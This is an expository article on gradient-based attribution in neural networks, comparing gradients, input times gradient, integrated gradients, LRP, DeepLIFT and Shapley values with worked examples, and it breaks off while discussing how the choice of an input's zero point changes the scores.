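# Sensitivity versus relevance in gradient-based attribution: why inputs are multiplied by gradients

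## Sensitivity and contribution: two questions about one prediction

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a single prediction of a trained machine-learning model. They score each part of the model's input (a photograph, a sentence, a row of measurements), and people use the scores to judge which parts mattered. A part can matter in two ways. The output may respond strongly to a small change in that part, or the part may account for a large share of the output. The gradient measures the response and takes little computation. Multiplying each input value by its gradient is the simplest attempt to estimate its share of the output, and researchers have used versions of that product since the late 1980s.

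### The gradient and how to compute it

Here, a model is a function *f* of *N* numbers, x₁ to x_N, that returns one number. The inputs might be temperature readings, the colour intensities of pixels, or the components of word vectors in a language model. The output might be a forecast. A classifier returns a number for every class, so to explain its output, one first picks a class *c* and works with its score S_c. That score can be the network's raw value for the class (the *logit*) or the probability that a final softmax step computes from the raw values.

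The model must also be *differentiable*, meaning that a small enough change in one input changes the output at a definite rate. Neural networks are differentiable except at isolated kinks. The rate for input x_i is the partial derivative ∂f/∂x_i, and the list of all *N* partial derivatives at one point is the *gradient* at that point. *Sensitivity* means one entry of the gradient, measured in units of output per unit of input.

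One could estimate a sensitivity by brute force, by changing one input by a small amount δ, running the model again, and dividing the change in output by δ. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a classifier whose cat score drops from 96.5% to 96.4% after a tiny change to the picture. Doing this for every input takes a lot of computation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, and the brute-force gradient requires a separate run for each, plus one for the original.

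Backpropagation computes the same derivatives in one forward and one backward pass. In a standard network, unit *j* adds up its weighted inputs, z_j = Σ w_ji x_i + b_j, and passes on x_j = φ(z_j), where φ is a fixed nonlinear function. The derivative of x_j with respect to x_i is therefore w_ji φ′(z_j). By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to an input is the product of these local derivatives along a path between them, summed over all such paths. The backward pass starts at the output, where the derivative is 1, and works towards the input one layer at a time, storing the derivative at each unit so that earlier units can reuse it. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of inputs, and multiplying by the inputs afterwards takes very little extra computation.

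### A worked example

Suppose the model is f = 3a + 0.5b and we want to explain its prediction at a = 0.1 and b = 4, which is 2.3.

| Input | Value | Gradient | Input times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| b | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

By gradient, a comes first by a factor of six. By the product, b comes first by a factor of nearly seven.

Units make the difference clearer. Suppose f forecasts how far a river will rise, in centimetres, from the last hour's rain in centimetres (a) and the hours since someone opened a sluice upstream (b). The gradients are 3 centimetres of rise per centimetre of rain and 0.5 centimetres of rise per hour. These have different units, so their ranking depends on the units chosen. If the rain is measured in millimetres instead, the value of a rises from 0.1 to 1 and its gradient falls from 3 to 0.3. The sluice now has the larger gradient, although the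 forecast has not changed. The products of gradient and value are 0.3 and 2.0 centimetres in both cases. Rescaling an input never changes its product, but moving its zero does, as in converting Celsius to kelvin. Pixels all share one unit, so their gradients can be compared directly, but a ranking by gradient still leaves out how large each pixel's value is.

A *contribution* is the share of an output, or of its difference from some reference output, that an explanation assigns to one input. It has the same units as the output. In the river model the shares are unambiguous, because setting the rain to zero lowers the forecast by 0.3 centimetres regardless of the sluice setting, and the two contributions, 0.3 and 2.0, add up to the total of 2.3. A contribution can also differ in sign from the sensitivity. If a could be negative, then at a = −0.1 its gradient would still be 3 but its contribution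 would be −0.3.

Someone deciding which instrument to improve needs the sensitivities. An error of 0.1 in the rain gauge shifts the forecast by 0.3, while the same error in the clock shifts it by 0.05. A more exact comparison multiplies each sensitivity by the error expected in that instrument, since a clock that is wrong by a full hour shifts the forecast by 0.5, more than the gauge does. Explaining why today's forecast is 2.3 centimetres requires the contributions, and the sluice accounts for most of it.

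Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, make the same point with money. Their model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The coefficients tell an investor where the next dollar should go, namely into the second. With $100,000 already in the first and $1,000 in the second, though, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second for $10,000. (The paper prints $1,000 for that last figure, which cannot be right given its own total.)

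In the same paper, Ancona and colleagues write that the two tasks converge only when the model is linear. This could mislead, because the two answers differ in the investment model, which is linear. Mucsányi and colleagues similarly treat the distinction as disappearing for linear models, just after they give the gradient as c and the effect of switching a feature off as c times the feature's value. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so multiplying it by the input's value gives the exact effect of removing the input. Without linearity, this product may or may not equal that effect.

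### Where the product came from

The idea is older than the literature on explaining predictions. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky wanted to know which units they could delete from a small network. They defined the "relevance" of a unit as the network's error without it minus the error with it. Computing this exactly takes a pass through the whole training set for every unit, so they looked for an approximation.

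They attached to each unit *i* an imaginary coefficient α_i that multiplies the unit's activity o_i on its way to the next layer. At α_i = 1 the network is unchanged, and at α_i = 0 the unit is gone. Relevance is then E(α_i = 0) − E(α_i = 1), where E is the error, and their estimate is the slope at the intact end:

ρ̂_i = −∂E/∂α_i, evaluated at α_i = 1.

By the chain rule, this measure is the activation times the gradient, with a minus sign. The coefficient α_i enters the network only through the product α_i o_i, so ∂E/∂α_i equals o_i times the derivative of E with respect to that product. At α_i = 1 the product is o_i, so for each training example ρ̂_i = −o_i ∂E/∂o_i. The minus sign is there because removing a useful unit raises the error. The measure differs from the modern score in that it uses the gradient of the error rather than of the output, and it describes a unit's role over a training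 set rather than in one prediction.

Mozer and Smolensky had already found a weakness in the estimate. With the usual squared error, the slope vanishes as the network approaches the right answers. In one of their toy problems, a unit that handled fifteen of sixteen cases scored 0.029, while the unit that handled the single exception scored 0.033. When they calculated relevance with the absolute error instead, the units scored 1.49 and 0.17, which put them in the right order. This is an early example of saturation, where the function is flat and the gradient is near zero even though the input has contributed to the output.

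Early methods for explaining individual predictions used the gradient alone. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens and colleagues, 2009) defined an explanation as the gradient of the class probability and applied it to tasks such as telling handwritten twos from eights. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a similar method for image networks. It took the largest absolute derivative among each pixel's three colour channels and displayed the results as an image called a saliency map.

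The pictures were noisy, and bright spots often fell in odd places. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) gives an example in which the Inception network, an image classifier, recognises a camera. Most of the high-gradient pixels lay outside the camera, though one would expect them to lie on it or on something informative such as the lens cap. They were still mostly outside it when parts of the picture to the left of the camera and above it were blanked out and the network was run again. These gradients may correctly measure sensitivity, since changing a background pixel could well disturb the score, but they are a poor guide to what produced the score.

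The product of input and gradient entered text analysis as a way to pick out the important sentences of film reviews. *Modelling, Visualising and Summarising Documents with a Single Convolutional Neural Network* (Denil, Demiraj and colleagues, 2014) scores each sentence by the dot product of its vector with the gradient at that vector. A follow-up six months later, *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014), gives the derivation. A word enters the network as a column of zeros with a single 1 at the word's place in the dictionary, and the network looks up the word's vector by multiplying this column by a table of vectors. The derivative with respect to that 1 is ⟨δ, w⟩, where w is the word's vector and δ is the gradient at that vector.

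So the same number is a plain sensitivity with respect to the indicator and an input times gradient with respect to the vector. Both descriptions hold because the indicator has the value 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. This is also why the α of Mozer and Smolensky works. Denil and colleagues read the score as a sensitivity, because they wanted the words that need the least change to affect the score the most. In their test, a separate classifier that saw only the top-ranked 20% of sentences reached 82.84% accuracy, compared with 83.04% on full reviews and 73.20% on randomly chosen sentences. But they did not test the plain gradient for comparison, so the result doesn't show whether the multiplication helped.

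Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, gave the multiplication its usual justification. According to Ancona and colleagues, its first purpose was to sharpen the maps. That is half of the story. The 2016 paper does claim that saliency maps are "substantially improved by simply multiplying the gradient with the input signal", and it supports the claim with heatmaps for the eye to compare. The same sentence goes on to a second reason, though: the product is a first-order Taylor approximation of how the output would change if the input were zero. Written out,

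f(x) − f(x with x_i set to 0) ≈ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

The right-hand side takes the slope at the current value of x_i and extends it in a straight line to zero. This is exact for the river model. In general, its accuracy depends on how closely the line matches the model.

Sharpness is the weaker of the two reasons. Ancona and colleagues point out that nobody knows how much of it comes from the photograph. Because the gradient is multiplied by the photograph, the photograph's edges will show up in the product even when the gradient is close to noise. A viewer who sees the outline of a dog in the map may therefore be seeing edges from the photograph and learning little about the network.

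The product came to be read as a contribution for other reasons. In 2016 Shrikumar and colleagues introduced it largely as a rival to their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its value on a reference input. They also showed that layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network in portions, reduces to the product under certain conditions. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) then described DeepLIFT's aim as decomposing a prediction into contributions, where the 2016 abstract had spoken of importance scores. Ancona and colleagues found that these methods share a form in which the input, or its difference from a reference, is multiplied by some version of a derivative. Occlusion, which sets an input to zero and runs the model again, also fits this form,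 because its score is exactly the input times the average derivative between zero and the input's present value. On their account, the multiplication makes a method measure an input's effect relative to a baseline, and any gain in sharpness is a side effect.

I find no sign that this settled the matter for everyone.

The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) still presents the multiplication as a filter that may reduce noise in the map.

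### Conflicting vocabulary

Different papers use the same words for sensitivity and for contribution, and "saliency" is the worst case. For Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, a saliency map shows the size of the gradient, and Mucsányi and colleagues define "saliency map" and "sensitivity map" as synonyms. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, use "sensitivity" for the gradient and reserve "saliency" for each input word's effect on the prediction, which they say input times gradient measures. They credit input times gradient to Denil and colleagues, who called their score saliency but interpreted it as a sensitivity.

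Nielsen and colleagues report that the literature uses attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. They themselves say the coefficients of a linear model represent the contributions of its inputs, which would make the contributions in the river example 3 and 0.5.

"Sensitivity" is also the name of an axiom for attribution methods. If two inputs differ in only one feature and the model's outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score, and a feature with no effect on the output must get zero. Nielsen and colleagues also use the name for completeness, the property that the scores add up to the output minus the output at the reference point. Both are requirements on contributions. The plain gradient, which Bastings and Filippova call sensitivity, can violate the Sensitivity axiom wherever the function is flat.

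Papers also define "local" and "global" differently. Ancona and colleagues call the gradient a local attribution and input times gradient a global one. Nielsen and colleagues' tutorial uses "global" for explanations of the whole model and "local" for explanations of a single prediction, so both scores are local by its definitions.

From here on, "sensitivity" means the partial derivative, and "contribution" and "relevance" both mean a share of the output, measured in the output's units. "Input times gradient" refers to a calculation, and it is an open question whether that calculation yields a contribution in nonlinear models.

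### Two meanings of "true driver"

Testing that question requires knowing which inputs "truly drove the prediction." That phrase can mean either the inputs the model used or the inputs that carry information about the target in the data, whether or not the model uses them.

Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network on ten examples with four inputs, whose correlations with the target were 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.0. The first input alone was enough for a perfect score. Averaged over 100 training runs, the inputs' estimated relevances were 0.46, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02. The second input carried information about the target, but the network's accuracy hardly depended on it.

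Even here, an input's usefulness for accuracy is related to its contribution to an output but is not the same quantity. The second input still had a sizeable weight (1.23, against 3.15 for the first), so it may have changed the output on particular examples without affecting the error much.

An attribution method should be judged by how accurately it reflects the model. If a network has learned to rely on a meaningless input, a good method should give that input a high score, even if the score looks wrong to someone who knows the subject. Ancona and colleagues warn that a method's errors are hard to tell from the model's errors, and that people tend to favour explanations that match their own expectations.

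Four kinds of evidence get around this difficulty to different degrees. Mathematical proofs can establish for which functions the product equals the contribution. Experimenters can build the data, the function or the model so that they know the correct scores in advance, and they have done so with numerical tables, images, text, biological sequences and molecules. For ordinary trained networks, the correct scores are unknown, so researchers usually delete the inputs with the highest scores and measure how much the output changes. Inside language models, they can replace a single activation, rerun the model and compare the measured change with the one predicted by activation times gradient. Mozer and Smolensky wanted to avoid the computation this requires.

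## When input times gradient equals the contribution, and when it fails

Input times gradient is accurate only to the extent that the function is close to a straight line between zero and the input's current value. For one large family of neural networks, the products provably add up to the output. For other functions, simple examples show how large the error can get.

### The Taylor approximation

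Suppose one input x_i falls to zero while the others stay where they are. If the function is smooth, Taylor's theorem gives the resulting change as

f(x) − f(x with x_i set to 0) = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i − ½ x_i² · ∂²f/∂x_i².

The first derivative is taken at the present input, and the second derivative, which measures curvature, is taken at some point between that input and zero. Input times gradient keeps the first-derivative term and drops the second-derivative term, which is therefore its error. For a given curvature, the error grows with the square of the input's value.

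A similar expansion lets all the inputs fall to zero together:

f(x) − f(0) ≈ Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i.

If the two sides are equal, the products satisfy completeness relative to the all-zero input. The choice of zero matters because adding a constant to the pixel encoding changes the products, as *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows with handwritten digits.

Both expansions are exact for a linear model f(x) = Σ w_i x_i + b, where the products w_i x_i sum to f(x) − f(0), since f(0) = b. In a nonlinear model, the products of input and gradient can correctly give the change in output from removing one input but not from removing all of them, or the reverse.

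*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes input times gradient as the first-order term of a Taylor expansion around the origin. That expansion would use the gradient at zero, but input times gradient uses the gradient at x and extrapolates back towards zero, which can give a very different number. For f(x) = x² at x = 3, the gradient is 0 at the origin and 6 at x = 3, so the first-order term of the expansion around the origin is 0, while input times gradient is 18.

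### Networks of ReLU units

Many image networks use the *rectified linear unit*, or ReLU, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU network is nonlinear, but at any input each unit is either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0. As long as no unit switches, the network computes f(x) = w·x + c, where w is the gradient and c is a constant. The constant comes from the *biases*, the fixed numbers b_j that units add to their weighted inputs.

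Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that c is zero if there are no biases. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number k multiplies its output by k. This carries through every layer, so f(kx) = k f(x). Now let k = 1 + ε for a tiny ε. The left side is f(x) + ε x·∇f(x) to first order, the right side is f(x) + ε f(x), and therefore

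f(x) = x·∇f(x).

To bring the biases back, they treat each one as the weight on an additional input whose value is always 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so the same result applies to it:

f(x) = Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i + Σ b_j · ∂f/∂b_j.

The second sum is the constant c. It resembles the intercept of a linear model, which causes no error because it equals the output at zero. In a ReLU network, though, c changes whenever a unit switches on or off, so its value at x need not equal f(0). When it doesn't, the sum of the products differs from the true total by f(0) − c.

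Some biases are easy to overlook. Batch-normalisation layers store running averages that act as biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these are often much larger than the explicit biases. An activation function other than ReLU adds another kind, because its tangent line at the current point usually misses the origin, and the line's intercept enters the sum as a bias would. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, links biases to depth because with fewer active ReLUs in the deep layers, the gradient shrinks and the biases supply more of the output.

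Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that a map with one score per input cannot hold all the information. A linear model of *D* inputs has *D* weights and an intercept, but the map has only *D* scores. They therefore give the biases their own scores. The total then matches the output, but part of it is assigned to parameters rather than inputs, so the scores only partly show how much each input contributed.

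One can also remove the biases from the network. To see what this achieves requires a second method, *integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed as a repair for the plain gradient. It moves in a straight line from a reference point x′ to the input and averages the gradient on the way:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

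Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Along the line, f changes at the rate Σ (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, and integrating that rate from x′ to x gives f(x) − f(x′).

If integrated gradients starts from a zero baseline and the network has no biases, averaging the gradient along the line from baseline to input makes no difference. Scaling the input by a positive factor α scales every unit's total by α, so no unit switches and the gradient is the same all along the line. Input times gradient then equals integrated gradients and needs only one gradient computation. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) proves this for networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and average or max pooling, when the output being explained is the raw class score.

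They also trained three image classifiers with and without biases to measure how much the biases matter. With biases, the mean absolute relative difference between the product and integrated gradients was 79.0% for AlexNet, 97.8% for VGG16 and 93.8% for ResNet-50. Without them, it was 1.2%, 0.4% and 0.0%, and the remaining difference came from approximating the integral numerically. Removing the biases lowered top-five accuracy only slightly, from 79.21% to 78.54% for AlexNet, from 90.44% to 90.25% for VGG16 and from 92.56% to 91.12% for ResNet-50.

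So the exact result is a poor guide to networks that have biases, even when the biases add little to accuracy. However, the comparison is with integrated gradients, so it does not establish which method gives more accurate attributions on ordinary networks. Unlike ordinary networks, bias-free networks always return zero for an all-zero input, and dimming a picture scales all their class scores equally, so the predicted class stays the same. Hesse and colleagues advise checking the effect on accuracy before removing biases from a new model.

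### Which functions have complete products

The bias-free result is a case of a much older theorem. A function is *homogeneous of degree k* if f(αx) = αᵏ f(x) for every positive α. Differentiating both sides with respect to α and then setting α = 1 gives Euler's theorem:

Σ x_i · ∂f/∂x_i = k f(x).

A bias-free ReLU network is homogeneous of degree 1, so its input-times-gradient products add up to the output. The functions x² and x₁x₂ have degree 2, so their products add up to twice the output. Hesse and colleagues show that for any degree k of at least 1, integrated gradients from zero equals the product divided by k. When k is greater than 1, the product is too large by a factor of k for every input, but it still ranks the inputs as integrated gradients does.

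Input times gradient can satisfy completeness for nonlinear functions, although Sarpong and Commey write that it does so "only when f is linear". Euler's theorem provides counterexamples, such as min(x₁, x₂) for positive inputs, which a small bias-free ReLU network computes as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3) the gradient is (1, 0), so the products are 1 and 0, and they add up to the output of 1. The survey also states that layer-wise relevance propagation distributes the whole output among the inputs and that it reduces to input times gradient in bias-free ReLU networks. Together, these statements imply that input times gradient satisfies completeness in those networks, even though they are generally nonlinear.

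The claim does hold for functions that are differentiable at zero. If the products are complete at every input, then f must be a constant plus a function g that is homogeneous of degree 1. For such a g, g(x) = g(αx)/α for every positive α. If g is differentiable at zero, the right-hand side approaches ∇g(0)·x as α shrinks, so g is linear. A network built from smooth activations such as tanh or the sigmoid is differentiable at zero, so the survey is correct about such networks. A bias-free ReLU network has a kink at zero, so its products can be complete even though the network isn't linear.

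### Worked failures

The table lists five small functions. The second column gives f(x) − f(0), and the last gives the drop in output when occlusion sets one input at a time to zero. For functions with two inputs, each pair lists x₁ first.

| Function and input | Total change | Gradient | Input times gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² at 3 | 9 | 6 | 18 | 9 | 9 |
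| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU(x − 1) at 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| x₁x₂ at (2, 5) | 10 | 5, 2 | 10, 10 | 5, 5 | 10, 10 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

When a function has only one input, that input's contribution relative to zero is the total change in the output as the input moves from zero to its actual value. Integrated gradients and occlusion both return this change. Input times gradient returns it only if the slope at the actual value equals the average slope between zero and that value. For x² at x = 3, the slope is 6 and the average slope is 3, so input times gradient gives 18, twice the correct contribution of 9.

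The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is the standard example of saturation. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and multiplying zero by the input doesn't help. Integrated gradients meets a slope of 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, which gives 2 × ½ = 1. (In repeating this example, Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, print the result as 2.)

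The same function has two biases, both equal to 1. Srinivas and Fleuret instead attribute the output of 1 to the outer bias and none of it to x. They prefer this to introducing a reference point because the result then doesn't depend on which reference one picks. But asking how raising x from 0 to 2 changed the output already uses 0 as the reference, and the answer is that the output rose by 1.

A bias can also make the product too large, as in ReLU(x − 1). The output is 0 until x passes 1, then rises with slope 1. At x = 3, the output is 2 but the product is 3, because the tangent line continues past the threshold to −1 at x = 0. The formula with biases adds this −1 to the product, which gives the correct output of 2.

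Integrated gradients can still be noisy in a saturated network. On a flat stretch of the path, the weighted slopes must add up to zero, but the individual slopes can be large and cancel. Walker and colleagues therefore multiply each gradient by the rate at which the output is changing at that point, so flat stretches contribute nothing. This loses completeness, although they state that their method keeps it. The scores from their formula add up to ∫₀¹ (df/dα)² dα, which is 2 for the saturation example, where the output changed by 1.

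### Interactions and the division of credit

The product x₁x₂ raises a different problem. Setting either input to zero lowers the output from 10 to 0, and input times gradient predicts both effects exactly because the function is linear in each input when the other is held fixed. But the two scores add up to 20, because each input is credited with the full 10 units that depend on both.

No pair of scores can match all three removals. Both scores must be 10 to match the single removals, but they must add up to 10 to match the removal of both inputs. Ancona and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their condition is that, for every subset of inputs, the scores in the subset add up to the change in output from setting that subset to zero. This is much stronger than completeness, which concerns only the removal of all the inputs together. Input times gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion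 and two methods described below all meet the stronger condition if and only if the model behaves linearly.

Completeness also doesn't determine how the total is divided among the inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret give a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. Integrated gradients from zero assigns x₁ and x₂ the values 10 and 6 at (4, 4), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). Srinivas and Fleuret call this reversal counter-intuitive, since the gradient is (3, 1) at all three points and the output is therefore more sensitive to x₁ at each of them.

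That objection treats sensitivity as a measure of contribution. Most of the path to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the region where x₂ has the larger weight, so it's reasonable for x₂ to get more credit. At (4, 4), the products of input and gradient are 12 and 4. They add up to 16, as the integrated gradients do, but they apply the slopes at (4, 4) to the whole path, so a correct total doesn't show that the credit is divided correctly.

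*Shapley values*, from cooperative game theory, divide the credit in another way. If we switch the inputs one at a time from their reference values to their actual values, each switch may change the output. An input's Shapley value is the change from switching that input, averaged over all possible orders. The values always sum to f(x) − f(x′), because every order starts at x′ and ends at x. SHAP is a family of methods that calculate or approximate these values, with several conventions for what it means for an input to be absent.

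For x₁x₂ at (2, 5), each input has a Shapley value of 5, because whichever input is added second gets all 10 units. Integrated gradients gives the same result. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients and input times gradient assign the whole output to x₁, because slightly increasing x₂ would not change it. But the Shapley values are ½ and ½, because the output is above zero only when both inputs are, and occlusion assigns 1 to each. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss this example, call the preference for one division over another "somewhat subjective". They defend integrated gradients as the only single-path method that always treats interchangeable inputs alike, but Shapley values, which average over many paths, also do this.

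### Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT

The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), known as LRP-z, divides the relevance r_j of unit *j* among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one added to its total:

r_i = Σ_j (w_ji x_i / z_j) · r_j, where z_j = Σ_i w_ji x_i + b_j.

In practice, a small number ε in the denominator prevents division by nearly zero. If one ignores ε, LRP-z is identical to input times gradient in a ReLU network. The proof by Ancona and colleagues works backwards from the output, with D_j standing for the derivative of the class score with respect to the activation x_j:

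1. The output unit's relevance is the score itself, and the derivative of the score with respect to itself is 1. So r_j = x_j D_j holds at the output.
2. Assume that r_j = x_j D_j holds throughout some layer. Substituting this into the rule gives r_i = x_i · Σ_j w_ji (x_j / z_j) D_j for the layer below.
3. The ratio x_j / z_j is a ReLU's output divided by its input. This is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, which is also the ReLU's slope.
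4. With the slope in place of the ratio, the sum is the chain rule for D_i. So r_i = x_i D_i holds in the layer below, and the argument repeats until it reaches the inputs.

When the denominator includes b_j, as it does here, each bias absorbs part of the relevance, and LRP-z equals input times gradient whether or not the network has biases. If b_j is left out, the inputs receive all the relevance, so LRP-z conserves the total but no longer equals input times gradient. For ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3, including the bias gives (3/2) × 2 = 3, the same as input times gradient, while leaving it out gives (3/3) × 2 = 2. Sarpong and Commey leave the biases out of their rule, so they limit the equivalence to bias-free networks.

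LRP-z also fails under saturation, as input times gradient does. The only hidden unit in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is off at x = 2, so no relevance can pass through it to x. Sundararajan and colleagues list LRP among the methods that avoid the saturation problem, but LRP-z cannot avoid it in a ReLU network.

For other activations, step 3 fails. At z = 2, tanh has a ratio of 0.48 but a slope of only 0.07. The ratio is still meaningful for tanh because the function passes through the origin, so the ratio is its average slope between 0 and z. The sigmoid equals ½ at zero, so its ratio grows without limit as z approaches zero. At z = 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP gave no meaningful maps with sigmoid or softplus units (softplus is a smooth version of ReLU that also stays above zero at z = 0). Relevance was concentrated on a few inputs, probably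 for this reason. The proof also doesn't cover attention or normalisation layers.

*DeepLIFT* replaces each unit's slope with its average slope between a reference input and the actual input, (φ(z) − φ(z̄)) / (z − z̄), where z̄ is the unit's total on the reference. It then multiplies the result by the input's difference from the reference. In the saturation example, the hidden unit's total goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The average slope is ½, so x contributes 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct.

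DeepLIFT can approximate integrated gradients quickly because it averages the slope of each unit separately, while integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole function. Ancona and colleagues found the two methods highly correlated in most of their tests. The approximation fails when the values of units are multiplied together, as in ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), where DeepLIFT no longer satisfies completeness. Average slopes also don't obey the chain rule. As Sundararajan and colleagues point out, two networks that compute the same function with different wiring can therefore get different DeepLIFT scores, although the networks must have the same gradients and integrated gradients.

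In a bias-free ReLU network with zero as the reference, input times gradient, LRP-z, DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give the same scores. Occlusion and Shapley values can still differ from them, as they do for min(x₁, x₂).

### What each method costs

For a model with *N* inputs, explaining one prediction takes:

| Method | Model passes | Do the scores add up to f(x) − f(reference)? |
|---|---|---|
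| Input times gradient | 1 forward, 1 backward | In bias-free ReLU networks and linear models |
| LRP-z, biases in the denominator | 1 forward, 1 backward | In bias-free ReLU networks and linear models |
| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | Yes, unless units multiply one another |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 of each | Yes, apart from numerical error |
| Occlusion, one input at a time | *N* + 1 forward | In linear models, but not in general |
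| Exact Shapley values | 2ᴺ forward | Yes |

The range for integrated gradients comes from Sundararajan and colleagues. Hesse and colleagues found that about 128 steps were enough on their image networks. DeepLIFT's additional forward pass is for the reference and can be reused for other predictions.

On a colour picture, occlusion needs as many runs as the brute-force gradient, more than 150,000. Covering patches of pixels reduces the number, but Ancona and colleagues show that patch size changes the map. Exact Shapley values already take more than a million evaluations for about 20 inputs and are generally impractical beyond that, so people estimate them from a sample of orders or subsets. The product is useful largely because, where it is exact, a single backward pass replaces hundreds of runs.

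### Which output to explain

A classifier has several outputs that one could differentiate, and the choice can change the explanation as much as the choice of method. Softmax turns the raw class scores into probabilities by the formula p_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j). Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work out the derivative of a probability, which one can rearrange as

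∂p_c/∂x_i = p_c · (∂S_c/∂x_i − Σ_j p_j · ∂S_j/∂x_i).

If the model is nearly certain of class *c*, then p_c is close to 1 and the sum is close to ∂S_c/∂x_i, so the bracket and the gradient are both close to zero. This is another form of saturation, and it affects the most confident predictions. Suppose there are two classes and the difference between their scores is a single input x. At x = 7, the probability is 0.9991 and its slope is 0.0009, so input times gradient is about 0.006, but setting x to zero would lower the probability by 0.499.

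Explaining the raw score avoids the problem, but the gradient of a single score is partly arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same arbitrary function g(x) to every class score. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the probabilities and the training loss stay the same, but the gradient of each score changes by ∇g. Training on class probabilities therefore does not favor any particular g.

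For instance, suppose the two class scores are 2a and 0. At a = b = 1, input times gradient for the first score gives 2 to a and 0 to b. Adding 5b to both scores leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, but b now gets 5 and appears to matter more than a. This is correct for that score, but b contributes nothing to the choice between the classes, which is usually what people want to explain.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, an image classifier. After an alteration that left the probabilities intact, heatmaps based on raw scores repeatedly highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while those based on probabilities did not change.

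An alteration like this is deliberate, and ordinary training seems to produce better-behaved scores. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that each score becomes an implicit model of what images in its class look like. When they trained networks to bring that model closer to the data, the gradient maps became more structured and explained the networks better. Moving it further from the data had the opposite effect. If they are right, a clear map of a single score may partly show what the class looks like, and reveal less about how the network distinguishes that class from others.

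Advice conflicts on whether to use probabilities or raw scores. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, but they think raw scores may work better for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, which weights the last convolutional layer's activations by their gradients. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that methods of the Grad-CAM type did better with probabilities and methods that integrate gradients did better with raw scores, while results for plain gradient methods fluctuated.

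Lerma and Lucas also suggest using the logarithm of the probability, though in their preliminary tests it seldom changed the maps noticeably. This is expected for a method that uses a single gradient, because the gradient of log p_c is the gradient of p_c divided by p_c. That divisor is the same for every input, so the ranking cannot change. The logarithm also does not prevent saturation, because the bracket still goes to zero.

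The difference between two class scores, S_c − S_d, avoids both problems. Any function added to both scores cancels, and the difference is computed without the softmax. In the example above, the difference is 2a with or without the added 5b, so b gets zero. In a bias-free ReLU network, the difference is also homogeneous of degree 1, so the products of input and gradient add up to it exactly. The explanation then applies to one comparison, such as why the network favoured "wolf" over "husky", and comparing with another class can change the attribution scores.

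## What zero means: the reference point that the multiplication assumes

The product of an input and its gradient depends on where the input's scale puts zero. For a count, such as the number of rooms in a house, zero means none. For temperatures and pixel codes, people chose zero for convenience, and a different choice would change the scores without changing the prediction.

### Moving the zero

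Take a trained model f₁ and add a constant m_i to each input, so that its user now records u = x + m. A second model, f₂(u) = f₁(u − m), makes the same predictions from the new records. In a neural network, only the first layer has to change. A unit there computes w·x + b, and if its bias becomes b − w·m, then on the new inputs it computes

w·(x + m) + b − w·m = w·x + b.

Its total is the same as before, so everything in the later layers is too.

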